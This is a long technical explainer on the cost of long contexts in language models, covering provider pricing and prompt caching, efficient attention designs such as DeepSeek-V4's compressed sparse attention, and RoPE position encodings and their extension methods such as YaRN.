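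Since the lengths were uniform, the average request was about sixteen times as long at the 256K window as at the 16K window, and by the simple calculation for Llama 3 70B, the cost should have risen by about the same factor. The measured increases are much smaller, probably because the cache was not the main bottleneck at short lengths. When caches are small, the batch can grow until arithmetic limits the speed, and saving more memory no longer helps. Qwen 3 Coder Next had the largest increase of the three, even though only a quarter of its layers use full attention, which makes its cache small for its depth. This is perhaps because it has only 3 billion active parameters and so does little other computation for each token.

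The test may also understate the cost for real users. The requests were all taken from the start of the same text and differed only in length, and vLLM's prefix caching normally stores a shared beginning only once. Unrelated conversations of the same lengths would have needed much more memory, so fewer would have fit in a batch. On the other hand, the test used the same number of GPUs at every window size, and a provider that offered only short windows might need fewer.

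A long context makes less difference for a single user. Belcak and colleagues also ran five open-weights models on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, with one request at a time. For several of the models, the time between tokens roughly doubled from the shortest contexts to the longest. With only one request, there is no batch to shrink, so the only added delay comes from reading a larger cache. Belcak and colleagues present all these effects as a reason to keep contexts short through frequent compaction.

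### Prices for long prompts

Companies usually charge per token, with a higher rate for output than for input. Some also charge a higher rate for long prompts. In 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* listed a surcharge for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, whose million-token windows were then in beta. Requests over 200K tokens cost twice the usual input rate and 1.5 times the usual output rate. Long requests also had separate usage limits.

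Anthropic dropped both rules in 2026. According to *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a 900K-token request costs the same per token as a 9K-token request.

OpenAI still charges a higher rate for long prompts, with the same multipliers for all three GPT-6 models. *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, lists an unchanged threshold of 272,000 input tokens for the model OpenAI released on November 17. The higher rate applies to the whole request, not just the tokens above the threshold, so lengthening a prompt from 272,000 to 273,000 tokens raises its price from $2.18 to $4.37.

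Google seems to be moving toward charging the same rate per token regardless of prompt length. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher rate for prompts above 200K tokens, while the smaller Flash models have a single rate. The largest Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, doubled in price on December 1, when their introductory rates ended. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) lists no higher rate for long prompts with either model.

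| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Long prompts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16 / $60 above 272K | TrustList |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | $4 / $18 above 200K | Google |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 / $20 | no surcharge listed | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | no surcharge listed | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | no surcharge listed | Anthropic |

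### Prompt caching

An agent that works on a long task may send hundreds of requests, each of which repeats the instructions and the history so far. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the key-value cache from one request and reuses it for the next request that begins with the same tokens, so the model runs prefill only on the new part. OpenAI's *Better prompt caching for GPT-6* (2026) mentions discounts of up to 90% on cached input, provided that the developer reuses the same beginning within 30 minutes.

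A stored cache can be reused only for the part of a new prompt that matches the old one from the first token. Beyond the first layer, a token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so changing one word near the beginning makes the cache unusable for everything after that word. Developers therefore put fixed instructions first and add new material at the end.

Discounts on cached input have grown in recent months. In October 2026, Anthropic cut the price of cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 10% to 5% of the normal input price. Cached input also costs 5% of the normal price for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon.

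Suppose an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra has a history of 200,000 tokens and adds 2,000 in its next request. Without caching, the input would cost about $1.62. With caching, the history costs $0.08 and the new tokens cost $0.02, since OpenAI charges $10 per million for tokens it adds to the cache. The total is $0.10, about a sixteenth of the uncached price.

The provider also has to store the cache between requests. According to TrustList, OpenAI's $10 rate covers 30 minutes of storage, while 12 hours cost $20. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $4.50 an hour per million tokens stored. A million-token cache for Llama 3 70B would fill slightly more than four H100s, which would cost about $16 an hour to rent. Google's lower price suggests that Gemini needs much less memory per token, or that Google moves idle caches from the AI chip's fast memory to cheaper storage.

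### What flat prices reveal about cost

A provider can charge a flat price per token even if its own cost per token varies with context length. It can set a price that covers its average request, and if most requests are short, the revenue from them can cover the long ones. Belcak and colleagues point out that retail prices often hide the cost of length from users. Anthropic may have removed its surcharge because long requests had become cheaper to serve or because it wanted to attract customers from competitors, but the reason can't be determined from the price list alone.

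Even at a flat price per token, a long request brings in more money, because the customer pays for the whole context again with every request. Suppose a company serves a model like Llama 3 70B at the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon, which are $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached input tokens. A request with a million cached tokens and a 1,000-token response brings in $0.22, and by the estimate for eight H100s, generating the response costs about $0.15. With a 10,000-token response, the request brings in $0.40, but generating the response costs about $1.49. Flat prices can therefore cover the cost of a short response to a long prompt but lose money on a long response.

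A surcharge doesn't measure cost, because cost rises gradually with context length while the price jumps once and then stays level. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same output rate for a request with 900,000 input tokens as for one with 300,000, though with full attention the longer request's cache would be three times as large.

Outsiders can only estimate the true cost of running the leading closed models. Belcak and colleagues averaged their three measurements and assumed that output from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol costs a fifth as much with a 16K window as with a window of 200K or more. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the dimensions of these models, and the ratio could be quite different if their caches are much smaller or larger. If a flat price lasts, it is some indirect evidence that long requests don't lose a great deal of money. If they did, heavy users would have every reason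 to send more of them, and the provider would probably bring the surcharge back.

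## Attention designs that reduce the cost of long contexts

Full attention with a complete key-value cache is the most expensive way to process a long text, and many recent models avoid part of the expense. The size of a model's cache is the product of four numbers:

cache = layers with their own cache × entries per layer × numbers per entry × bytes per number

The size of a model's cache is the number of layers that store entries, times the number of entries per layer, times the bytes per entry. An entry is what a layer stores for one token or for a group of neighboring tokens. Designers have found ways to reduce each of these numbers, and the savings multiply. A model can also read only a few of its entries for each new token, which saves time but not memory. Some layers avoid a growing cache by keeping only the most recent tokens or a summary of fixed size. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the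 Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, combines most of these methods. Its long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with 327,680 for Llama 3 70B.

### Smaller entries

Grouped-query attention makes entries smaller by sharing keys and values among heads. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses all the keys and values of a layer into one short vector. The layer multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix W to obtain this short vector c, the latent, and stores only c. Each head has two further matrices, A and B, that turn the latent into a key and a value:

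c = Wx

k = Ac

v = Bc

During decoding, the model multiplies the query q by Aᵀ once and takes the dot product of the result with each stored latent c. It doesn't have to rebuild each key Ac, because q · (Ac) equals (Aᵀq) · c.

An entry in DeepSeek-V3.2 has 576 numbers (512 for the latent and 64 for the token's position), compared with 2,048 in Llama 3 70B. It would have 32,768 if each of DeepSeek-V3.2's 128 heads stored its own key and value of 128 numbers each. The drawback of the latent is that each head compares much longer vectors, so decoding takes about four times as much arithmetic per entry. The smaller entries are often worth the extra arithmetic, since the GPU spends much of its decoding time waiting for memory.

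A cache can also store each number in fewer bits. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a cache that uses 16 bits for the 64 numbers that carry position and 8 bits for the rest, which nearly halves its size. The cache in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses 4 bits per number. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that takes one more byte. DeepSeek trained the model with this rounding so that the weights could adapt, and reports only a marginal loss of quality. It kept 8 bits for the most recent tokens because they were more sensitive to rounding.

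### Layers that share a cache

In YOCO, a design from 2024, all the layers in the upper half of the model reuse keys and values computed from the lower half's output. This saves memory, and it also shortens prefill because most prompt tokens only have to pass through the lower half.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a version of this idea. Its lower 20 layers form an encoder and its upper 20 form a decoder. The decoder computes its long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output, and only the last 128 tokens of a prompt go through the decoder before the response begins. The model therefore has 8 billion active parameters during prefill and 16 billion during decoding, which suits agents that read much more text than they write.

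### Merging tokens and skipping entries

A layer can merge the entries of m neighboring tokens into one, usually as a weighted average whose weights depend on the text. This divides both the memory and the number of comparisons by m, but the model can no longer look up a single token within the group.

Sparse selection keeps the entries but reads only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3.2, each layer has an indexer, a small additional attention mechanism that estimates which earlier tokens matter. The indexer gives token s the following score for the current token t:

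Iₜₛ = Σₕ wₜₕ · max(0, qₜₕ · kₛ)

Here h runs over the indexer's heads, and the weights w depend on the current token. The layer then runs ordinary attention over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer's keys have only 128 numbers, and it works in low precision, so each score takes little compute. But it scores every earlier token, so its work per token grows linearly with the context, and its work for a whole prompt still grows quadratically.

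How many tokens a model has to read depends on the task. In *LOCKS*, Hwang (2026) divided the caches of existing models into pages of 16 tokens, stored a small summary of each page's keys, and used the summaries to find the pages that would receive the most attention, all without training. On texts of more than 100,000 tokens, a 9-billion-parameter model limited to 2,048 tokens per head did as well overall as with the full cache, while attending to only about 2% of the text. At 512K tokens, each decoding step was 1.8 times as fast.

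Smaller budgets failed on some tasks but not others. Hwang also tested a small reasoning model on problems from two mathematics tests, the AIME competition and the easier MATH-500. With only 64 tokens per head, the model solved 56% of the MATH-500 problems but none of the AIME problems, even with a selector that computed every page's exact share of the attention. A better indexer couldn't have helped, because the relevant information did not fit into 64 tokens. The same budget failed on a task that required counting words throughout a text.

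A tree-structured index can avoid scoring every entry. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) describes a model that summarizes groups of keys, then groups of those summaries, and so on. Each query starts at the top of the tree and searches only the most promising groups at each level. Suppose a million entries are divided into groups of 100, those groups are combined into larger groups of 100, and the search follows the ten best groups at each level. It computes 100 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,100 scores instead of a million. However, if a summary high in the tree is misleading, the search misses everything below it. Millidge reports that the method preserved performance on retrieval, mathematics and coding after about a billion tokens of additional training.

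### Recent windows and fixed-size states

With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the last w tokens, so the cache stops growing once the text is longer than the window. Information can travel further through a stack of such layers, because the vectors in one layer's window already contain information from the windows of the layer below. L layers can in principle reach back about L × w tokens, but the reach seems much shorter in practice. With 40 layers and 128-token windows, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could reach back 5,120 tokens, yet when DeepSeek rebuilt the windows' contents from just the last 128 tokens, the responses were almost as good.

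Linear attention keeps a summary of the whole text in a matrix of fixed size. It omits the softmax, so the model can add each token's key and value to a running sum S and multiply that sum by the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

When keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 numbers per head, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. S stays that size however long the text is.

If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying S by an earlier key returns exactly the value stored with it. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 perpendicular keys, so in a longer text the stored values begin to interfere with one another. Gated DeltaNet, a recent kind of linear attention, reduces the interference by removing old content before it writes:

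Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. A smaller α makes older content fade faster, and a larger β replaces more of the value already stored under the same key.

State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state through the text. According to Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, they are mathematically closely related to linear attention and, like it, are good at summarizing and classifying but bad at reproducing exact details from much earlier in the text. Most models with such layers therefore also include some full attention.

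### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 on April 24, 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 61 layers that mostly alternate between two kinds of attention. In 30 layers, compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to 1,024 entries selected by an indexer (512 in the smaller V4-Flash). In the other 31, heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to all the entries. Each entry is a single vector of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value.

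Each entry is a weighted average of 8 tokens, the 4 in its own group and the 4 before them, so consecutive entries overlap. Each of an entry's 512 numbers has its own set of weights, so some numbers can come mainly from one token and others from another.

Both kinds of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens individually. A token can't read the entry for its own unfinished group, because that entry would contain information from later tokens. Without this 128-token window, it would have no access to the tokens just before it, which are often the most relevant, and a heavily compressed layer would have nothing to read near the start of a text.

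The table shows the counts for one layer at 1,048,576 tokens. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the numbers of layers come from the vLLM team, which adapted its serving program to both models.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V4-Pro, groups of 4 | V4-Pro, groups of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of layers | 61 | 30 | 31 |
| Entries stored | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 8,192 |
| Entries the indexer scores | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | none |
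| Entries attention reads | 2,048 | 1,024 + 128 recent | 8,192 + 128 recent |

Across all layers, V4-Pro stores about 8 million compressed entries and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 64 million. For each new token, however, V4-Pro's attention reads 292,000 entries, more than twice the 125,000 that DeepSeek-V3.2 reads. At this length, V4-Pro saves computation in the indexer, not in the attention that follows.

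A rough calculation from the published dimensions puts V4-Pro's FLOPs per token at 26% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, close to the 27% that *DeepSeek-V4* reports. V4-Pro's indexer has 64 heads of 128 numbers, so it does 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 FLOPs per entry, or 0.13 trillion FLOPs per token over 30 layers of 262,144 entries. An indexer of the same size in DeepSeek-V3.2 does about 1.05 trillion. With the weights and the main attention included, the totals are roughly 0.30 trillion for V4-Pro and 1.16 trillion for DeepSeek-V3.2.

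The cache shrinks even more. The vLLM team estimates that in 16-bit precision, a request of this length takes 90 GB with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10.3 GB with V4-Pro. Storing the entries in 8 bits and the indexer's keys in 4 bits roughly halves V4-Pro's figure. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro's cache at 10% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and at about 2% of what grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads would need. A server with 500 GB free for caches can hold a single request of a million tokens for Llama 3 70B. It could hold about a hundred for V4-Pro if it still had that much space after loading V4-Pro's much larger weights. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOPs and 7% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2.

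### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash supports the same million-token window as V4-Flash with about a quarter of the cache. DeepSeek's first model needed about 389 KB of memory per token, 437 times as much as V4.1-Flash.

Most of the reduction comes from sharing between layers. The two lowest layers have only a 128-token window. The other 18 encoder layers form three groups of six. In each group, the first layer merges every 2 tokens into one entry and runs an indexer, and the next five reuse both the entries and the selection. The 20 decoder layers share a single cache with one entry per token. For each token, the model therefore stores

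3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries

At 4 bits per number, an entry takes 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scale factors. The matching indexer key takes another 68 bytes, for a total of 356. Multiplying by 2.5 gives the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports. A million tokens take 0.89 GB, plus a few megabytes for the recent windows.

DeepSeek also dropped the layers that read every heavily compressed entry. Each long-range attention layer in V4.1-Flash reads 512 selected entries and the last 128 tokens, however long the context is. The decoder's first layer scores the whole text and sets aside up to 16,384 promising positions. Four later decoder layers make new selections from this pool, and the remaining 15 reuse an earlier selection.

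As the context grows from 4K to 1M tokens, the computation for each generated token rises by a quarter. DeepSeek weights operations by precision in this comparison, counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. The rise comes from the four indexers that still scan the full context, three in the encoder and one in the decoder. At a million tokens, they score 2.6 million entries for each new token, about a third as many as V4-Pro's indexers. Based on the published dimensions, this scoring takes about 21 billion FLOPs, compared with 32 billion for the weights.

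The cache and the indexers' work for each generated token therefore still grow linearly with context length. The total work of the encoder's indexers during prefill remains quadratic, though it is far smaller than with full attention. At ten million tokens, the indexers' scanning would take several times as much arithmetic as applying the model's weights.

The smaller cache also reduces the storage needed for prompt caching. With DeepSeek-V4, the 128-token windows took up nearly half of the stored cache, because every layer has its own window and the model does not compress it. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps the windows for only a few minutes and the rest of the cache for at least 72 hours. If a user returns after the windows are gone, the model rebuilds them approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. Rebuilding them exactly would require processing thousands of tokens. Altogether,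 V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth as much long-term storage as V4-Flash.

### Effects on accuracy

Published results rarely show how much each of these methods reduces accuracy. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache. But V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many parameters, not counting a separate lookup memory, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. The larger size and additional training could offset any accuracy lost to compression.

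Retrieval tests at different lengths give some indication. In the hardest version of MRCR, a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one. *DeepSeek-V4*, an introduction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256K tokens but only 0.59 at a million. Models with full attention also lose accuracy as the context fills up, so compression may not be the cause. Still, a model that can process a million tokens efficiently does not necessarily retrieve information from them reliably.

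### Hybrids and MiniMax's return to full attention

Many current models combine a few full-attention layers with layers that use fewer computing resources. The table shows the layouts of four open-weights models that Belcak and colleagues ran on a desktop computer.

| Model | Layers with full attention | Other layers | Context window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | one in four | Gated DeltaNet | 256K |
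| Gemma 4 31B | some | 1,024-token sliding window | 256K |
| Step 3.7 Flash | one in four | 512-token sliding window | 256K |
| MiniMax M2.7 | all | none | 200K |

In Qwen 3.6, only the full-attention layers have a cache that grows with context length, so the cache is about a quarter as large as it would be if every layer used full attention. This reduction is a constant factor, so at four times the context length, the cache is about as large as a full-attention cache at the original length. Computation in the full-attention layers still grows quadratically with context length during prefill. These layers are hard to remove entirely because the model depends on them to retrieve exact details.

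A Gated DeltaNet layer can keep a rough summary of the whole text, while a sliding-window layer keeps recent tokens exactly and drops everything older. Gemma 4 uses sliding windows in its lower-compute layers, so it relies on its full-attention layers for direct access to distant passages.

The Chinese company MiniMax built MiniMax-M1 as a hybrid of linear and full attention, but its successor, M2, used full attention in every layer. Ramirez and colleagues summarize MiniMax's reasons for the change. During development, hybrid versions matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale they did clearly worse on multi-step reasoning. The software for serving hybrids was also less mature, particularly for storing states in low precision, reusing prompts and speculative decoding, in which a small program drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Ramirez and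 colleagues work for Subquadratic, a startup that sells an alternative to hybrids, so they have an interest in this account.

The software problems are plausible because a fixed-size state is harder to manage than a cache. If two prompts share their first 10,000 tokens, a server can cut an ordinary cache at that point and reuse it. A state has already mixed in everything that came later, so the server needs a copy saved at exactly that point. Similarly, when the model rejects a draft token during speculative decoding, the server can delete that token's entries from a cache but has to restore an earlier copy of a state. Rounding errors are also a concern because the model updates the same state repeatedly.

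Better software can solve much of this. For DeepSeek-V4, the vLLM team manages the partly filled groups of tokens with its existing sliding-window code, so prompt reuse still works. The weakness in reasoning is more serious because standard benchmarks didn't reveal it, so a developer might discover it only after training a large model. Qwen's continued use of a hybrid suggests that the weakness is tolerable with enough full-attention layers or the right training, but it doesn't show that the hybrid reasons as well as a full-attention model of the same size.

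Belcak and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly proposed models that need the same computing resources per token at any context length, but that none has become the basis of a popular language model.

### SubQ

Subquadratic, a Miami startup, says it has built such a model, called SubQ. The company launched in May 2026 with $29 million in funding and offered SubQ with a window of 12 million tokens. According to The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, the claim drew comparisons with Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, but outside tests later supported much of it.

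Ramirez and colleagues describe a later version, SubQ 1.1 Small. The company took an open-weights model with a 262K window, replaced its full attention with a sparse method, and continued training at lengths of up to 2 million tokens. They say that selecting tokens and attending to them both take linear time. The method reduces attention arithmetic by a factor of 2.1 at 32K tokens and 64.5 at a million, compared with full attention. At 12 million tokens, the model attends to 0.13% of token pairs. These figures are all consistent with a fixed budget of about 16,000 tokens per query, many more than the 512 to 2,048 entries that DeepSeek's models select.

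Attending to a fixed number of tokens is easy to do in linear time. Finding the right 16,000 among 12 million without scoring all of them is harder, and the company has not disclosed how its model does this. Outsiders can measure the model's speed and accuracy, but they can't reproduce the method or check whether it is linear at every length. One of the company's measurements may also overstate the model's speed advantage. On an H100, a single layer took 966 milliseconds for a million tokens, compared with 54,164 for FlashAttention-2, but the newer FlashAttention-3 is considerably faster than FlashAttention-2 on that chip.

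The outside evidence for multi-million-token contexts is fairly thin. Subquadratic hired Appen, an AI data company, to test its models. *Technical Benchmark Brief* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that the models found a single hidden fact in all 50 samples at both 1 million and 2 million tokens, and in 98% at both 6 million and 12 million. Finding one distinctive fact is the easiest kind of long-context task. The two longest tests also used a "nano" variant, but Ramirez and colleagues present the results as those of SubQ 1.1 Small. The company reports a score of 99.12% on RULER, a broader set of 13 retrieval and counting tasks, but only at 128K tokens, well within the window of the model it started from.

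Results on harder retrieval tests are less consistent. For the first SubQ, Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* reports MRCR scores of 83 for a research model and 65.9 for the production model. An outside party verified only the production model's score. Appen's *Technical Benchmark Brief* reports 86.2% on 100 samples of the eight-request version of MRCR, at lengths between 512K and a million tokens. The tests may have differed in setup as well as in the model used. None covers harder retrieval beyond a million tokens.

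On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, which has a window of 4 million tokens. The company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% at that full length on RULER, a much harder test than finding one fact. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, it reports 66.4% for Savant, 71.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 59.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5. These are the company's own figures.

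Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce the first token of a response to a million-token prompt and 45 seconds for 4 million tokens. Quadrupling the prompt length multiplies the time by about 4.4, whereas it would multiply the arithmetic of full attention by 16. This fits the claim of linear time, though a method with a small quadratic term could give similar results over this range. Customers can repeat the measurement, since the model is on sale.

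The company plans to return to 12 million tokens. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson (2026) of SiliconANGLE that customers first need time to get used to 4 million, since they typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when a model accepts a million. There may also be a technical reason to wait. Ramirez and colleagues ran into numerical problems in SubQ 1.1 Small at about 8 million tokens and above, where some values became too small for the 16-bit format to represent.

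## Position encodings and failure beyond the trained length

More efficient attention makes long texts practical to process, but a model also has to represent each token's position, and most position encodings work badly at distances that never occurred in training.

### Learned positions

Attention by itself ignores word order. In the first layer, it would produce the same output for the final period in "dog bites man." as in "man bites dog."

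The original 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector. GPT-2, GPT-3 and Meta's OPT instead added learned vectors from a table, according to *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024).

Such a table sets a hard limit on the context window. Storage would have allowed a much longer table. GPT-3's has 2,048 × 12,288 numbers, or about 25 million, and a million rows would have added only about 12 billion to the model's 175 billion parameters. But a row is useful only if training includes sequences long enough to reach it. Developers can stretch a trained table by computing new rows between the old ones. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, note that researchers did this with image models for up to four times the original length, and they expect a similar method to work for OPT.

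### Rotary position embedding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, looked for an encoding in which the attention score depends on the content of two tokens and the distance between them, but not on where the two stand in the text. Their solution, RoPE, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates the point by the angle mθ:

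x₁′ = x₁ cos mθ − x₂ sin mθ

x₂′ = x₁ sin mθ + x₂ cos mθ

The dot product of two points is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation doesn't change the lengths. If φ is the angle between a query and a key before rotation, then for a query at position m and a key at position n,

q′ · k′ = |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

The score depends on position only through the difference m − n, so tokens at positions 100 and 105 get the same score as tokens at positions 1,000 and 1,005 if their queries and keys are the same. The method adds no weights and does not change the values.

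A single pair would be ambiguous, because its angle repeats after every full turn. RoPE therefore gives each pair its own rate. A head of size dₕ has dₕ/2 pairs, numbered from i = 0, and

θᵢ = b^(−2i/dₕ)

where b is a constant called the base, originally 10,000. The attention score is the sum of all the pairs' contributions, divided by √dₕ as before.

With a head size of 128, there are 64 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian (57°) per token and completes a turn in about 6 tokens. The slowest needs

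2π × 10,000^(126/128) ≈ 54,400 tokens

for a full turn. Fast pairs help a head tell neighboring tokens apart. Slow pairs barely change from one token to the next, which makes them suitable for comparing content across long distances.

### Why models fail past the trained length

Llama 2 has this base and head size, and its trained length is 4,096 tokens. Over that distance the slowest pair turns by only 27°, and 18 of the 64 pairs don't complete a turn. The fast pairs go through every angle many times during training, so longer texts give them no new angles. Distances beyond 4,096 tokens turn the 18 slow pairs to angles that didn't occur in training. At 32,768 tokens the slowest pair reaches 217°. If its query and key pointed in the same direction before rotation, its contribution now has the opposite sign. The cosine is −0.80, compared with at least 0.89 within the trained length.

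Chen and colleagues measured the effect on the first LLaMA models, which had a trained length of 2,048 tokens. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it seems to be choosing among. On books, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model's.

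The model failed on a question at position 3,000 even when the answer was at position 2,900, so it had lost more than access to distant text. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the attention score, which is a sum of cosines that training constrains only at the distances it covers. They fitted such a sum to random points and found that it stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to a distance of 2,048 but exceeded 8,000 further out. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a distant token with a score in the thousands would receive practically all the attention, leaving almost none for nearby tokens. The fitted points didn't come from a real model's queries and keys, so the result shows that such scores are possible but not how often they occur.

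Ordinary training on longer texts extended LLaMA 7B's usable context very slowly. After 10,000 steps with 8,192-token sequences, the model could retrieve a hidden number from 2,560 tokens back, up from 2,048.

### Interpolation, a larger base and YaRN

Position interpolation shrinks the positions until they fit into the trained range. To extend a model from L tokens to L′ = sL, it replaces each position m with

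m′ = m / s

With s = 8, the model processes token 32,768 as if it were at position 4,096. This is the same as dividing every rate θᵢ by s. The model has to handle fractional positions, but these lie between positions seen in training, and the scores change smoothly there. With this change alone, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 16 at 8,192 tokens. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, its perplexity fell to 7.1, and versions with windows of up to 32,768 tokens could retrieve the hidden number from anywhere in the window.

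Dividing positions by s reduces precision at short range. When s is 16, the angle between neighboring tokens in the fastest pair is 3.6° instead of 57°. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LLaMA 7B's score fell from 76.1 to 73.2 with an 8K window and to 64.7 with a 32K window. The effect on other tests was smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ requires close attention to word order.

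In June 2023, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed raising the base instead, under the name "NTK-aware" scaling:

b′ = b · s^(dₕ/(dₕ−2))

The exponent slows the slowest pair by a factor of exactly s and leaves the fastest unchanged. For s = 8 and a head size of 128, the new base is about 82,700. The pairs in between slow down by less than s, so some of them still reach angles that did not occur in training. For example, the 49th pair covers 65% of a turn in 4,096 tokens with the original base and would cover 107% in 32,768 tokens with the new one. This is one reason developers usually choose a larger base than the formula gives. Meta's Code Llama used a base of 1 million.

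Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treat the pairs according to the number of turns each makes within the original trained length, r = Lθ/2π. For Llama models they recommend

γ = 0 if r < 1, γ = 1 if r > 32, and γ = (r − 1)/31 in between

θ′ = (1 − γ) θ/s + γθ

YaRN fully interpolates pairs that never complete a turn and leaves the rate of pairs with more than 32 turns unchanged. It also multiplies all attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², or 1.46 for s = 8, which partly offsets the weakening of attention over many tokens. The table shows how much each method slows five of the 64 pairs when it extends Llama 2 from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

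| Pair | Tokens per turn, original | Interpolation | Larger base | YaRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 8 × slower | unchanged | unchanged |
| 17 | 63 | 8 × | 1.7 × | unchanged |
| 33 | 628 | 8 × | 2.9 × | 3.6 × |
| 49 | 6,283 | 8 × | 4.9 × | 8 × |
| 64 | 54,410 | 8 × | 8 × | 8 × |

Peng and colleagues used each method to extend LLaMA 7B's context window from 2K to 32K tokens, with 400 steps of fine-tuning per method, then compared the resulting models on standard tests with short questions. The scores below are percentages.

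| Method | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 51.0 | 77.8 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| Interpolation | 44.8 | 70.2 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| Larger base | 47.4 | 73.9 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| YaRN without the score multiplier | 48.5 | 76.6 | 32.7 | 33.4 |
| YaRN | 48.1 | 77.2 | 30.0 | 35.1 |

Interpolation reduced the MMLU score almost to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Both versions of YaRN lost much less, though the multiplier had no consistent benefit at short range. Some of the decline may also come from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of old books. The losses were smaller for the stronger Llama 2 7B, whose MMLU score fell from 43.8 to 41.7 after an extension from 4K to 128K. Its HellaSwag score rose slightly.

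A program can avoid most of the short-range degradation by adjusting s to the current length of the text, so that a short prompt gets the original encoding. But whenever s changes, the rotation of every earlier key changes too, so the server has to cache the keys before rotation and rotate them again at each step.

LongRoPE, which Ding and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, replaces the formulas with a search. An evolutionary algorithm tries slowdowns for each pair and keeps those that give the lowest perplexity. It also sets how many tokens at the start of the text keep their original positions. The researchers fine-tuned models at lengths of up to 256K tokens, then searched again to reach about 2 million without more fine-tuning. This extension hurts performance on short texts, so they ran another search for settings that suit short inputs. The program switches between the two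 sets of settings according to input length.

### How large the base has to be

Avoiding unfamiliar angles isn't sufficient. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, derived a minimum base for each context length. They compared the score that a query gives to a similar key with the score it gives to a random one at the same distance m. Under simple assumptions about the vectors, the average difference is proportional to

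B(m) = Σᵢ cos(mθᵢ)

At distance zero every cosine is 1, so a head with 64 pairs has B = 64. At larger distances, the cosines of the fast pairs mostly cancel out, and B comes mainly from the slow pairs. Once enough slow pairs have turned past 90°, B can become negative, and a similar token then scores lower on average than a random one. On this account, a model can use a context of length L only if B stays at or above zero at every distance up to L.

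| Context length | Minimum base |
| --- | --- |
| 4K | 27,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million |
| 256K | 36 million |
| 1M | 510 million |

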